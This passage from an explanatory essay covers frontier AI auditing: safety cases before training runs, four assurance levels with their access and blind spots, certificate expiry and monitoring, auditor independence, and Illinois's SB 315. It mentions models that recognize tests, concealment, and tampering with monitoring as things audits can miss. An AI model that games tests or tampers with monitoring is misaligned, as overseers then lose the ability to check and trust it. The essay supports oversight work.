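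In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made a similar proposal, calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The Council's demand for explicit claims is hard to meet here because, unlike a rail signal with its few outputs and known purpose, a more capable model might do things during training that nobody can fully list in advance.

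The proposal includes blocking thresholds for models that recognize tests and records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal covers only this type of training, not the use of finished models.

A developer that writes its own safety case has an incentive to leave out unfavourable evidence. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI counters this by having a colleague write a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the argument. The training team must respond to the report, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the case. If a new problem could invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs.

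The dissenter may find technical mistakes, but both the dissenter and the leaders with a veto work for a company that wants the run to finish. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release.

### Assurance levels for AI audits

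An AI company can call both a three-week test and a three-year inspection an "audit", so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes all the access the auditor has at the previous levels.

| Level and duration | Typical access | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its chain of thought; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
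| AAL-2, moderate: months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; safety cases; incident records; staff interviews | Faults in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware |
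| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown weaknesses in trusted cryptography |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as already achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but only with heavy investment.

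The levels also differ in how much of the company they cover. An AAL-1 verdict applies to one system, while at AAL-3 everything the company does is presumed to be in scope. An auditor can be right that a company's best-known product is safe and miss a riskier version that only employees use. Similarly, the lender might have no neighbourhood rule in its software for personal loans but have one in its software for car loans.

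The lender's audit is closest to AAL-1, although its covert applications test for one kind of concealment, which AAL-1 does not.

The levels rank audits by access and effort, but nobody has measured what share of faults auditors find at each level. More access may not help an auditor who uses it badly. In AuditBench's trials with planted faults, the most successful tools used only the model's text. A company could test the ranking by planting the same faults for teams at different levels and comparing how many each team finds.

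Some investigations also don't fit the scale. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack read tens of thousands of the agents' messages, which is more than AAL-1 requires, but they couldn't query the main model, which AAL-1 requires. A report on such an investigation should list what the investigators had access to instead of giving only a level.

### When a verdict expires

Like Littlewood, the National Research Council treats a modified system as a new one. A change to one part of a program can affect other parts, so the developer should re-examine the evidence and rerun the tests after every modification. Ideally, most of the original case will still apply.

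A verdict can also become outdated when the software hasn't changed. In the Council's example, a safety system at an industrial plant is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, and its designers expect at most 10 demands a year. That allows about one failure a century. If the plant actually makes 200 demands a year, the system could fail once every five years. The Council would take the system out of service, or protect the plant in another way, until someone has shown that the system is dependable enough for the new conditions.

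The March verdict on the lender would not cover a second city, because none of the applications had an address there. It would also need review if someone discovered that lenders can recognize covert applications by how fast the auditor fills in the form.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that lapse or drop to a lower level when one of these changes materially. Deciding what counts as material is difficult, because a new tool or a looser filter can change how an AI system behaves even if the model's weights stay the same. A certificate that is voided by every adjustment may not last a week, but if the company decides which adjustments matter, it can keep a certificate that no longer describes its system. The auditor should therefore specify in the verdict which changes void the certificate,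 before anyone knows which ones the company will want to make.

Some companies combine scheduled reviews with such triggers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes the model's abilities or connecting the model to other software increases the risk.

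Monitoring can keep the verdict on the lender current between full audits. The server company could send the auditor a daily fingerprint of the program, a short code calculated from the whole file. The program has almost certainly not changed as long as the fingerprint stays the same. If the fingerprint changes, the auditor can suspend the verdict that day and find out what the lender altered.

Without fingerprints, the auditor could submit 100 random pairs a day. If an update introduced a rule that affected 1 in 1,000 applicants, the auditor would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it within 30 days, provided the software didn't recognize the tests. At 60,000 applications a year, the rule would affect about five people in that time. With 10 pairs a day, reaching the same chance would take 300 days, and the rule would affect about 49 people.

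### Who pays and who grants access

Many auditors depend on the audited company for their fee, and nearly all depend on it for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that payment must not depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven to stay below 15 per cent, which is difficult when there are so few frontier AI developers. At AAL-3, the paper would require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit.

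An unpaid auditor can still feel pressure over access, as some of the drafting decisions in the Hugging Face investigation showed.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. On 23 September, the site that published 卜's article reported that OpenAI would let outside organizations evaluate safety while it developed and trained models.

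Anthropic's earlier policy was much narrower. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it promised an outside review of a risk report only if both the company had heavily redacted the report and the model was "highly capable", which was a very high bar.

Both pledges are voluntary, so either company can narrow or withdraw its own. Their value also depends on who chooses the evaluators, what they may examine, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. OpenAI's November account of its safety reviews names an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as bodies that may examine its decisions, but neither is an outside evaluator.

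OpenAI has since proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open who would enforce this. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own models' scores. Outsiders can't verify these scores because they come from the company's internal code.

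Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, will require outside audits. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The software reseller Carahsoft adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

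MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* explains that the auditor has to judge whether the developer follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. This is an audit of the company's process. The Act lists subjects that the framework must address, including catastrophic risks and cybersecurity, but the developer writes the framework itself. A company could therefore pass by following weak rules, which is similar to Power's fear that audits would become checks of paperwork.

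An annual audit also leaves long gaps. Developers must publish a new transparency report when they release a substantially modified model, but they write that report themselves, and the next audit could be almost a year away.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the cost estimates for the assurance levels are right, an AAL-2 audit costs about as much as the maximum fine for a first violation, so the fine alone may not persuade a developer to pay for a thorough audit. Developers may worry more about what customers and investors would think of a missing or critical report.

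Congress could also override the duty before the first audits are due. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi quotes a summary of a June 2026 proposal in which OpenAI asked for a federal framework similar to SB 315 that would replace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that it would keep supporting state laws until Congress acts.
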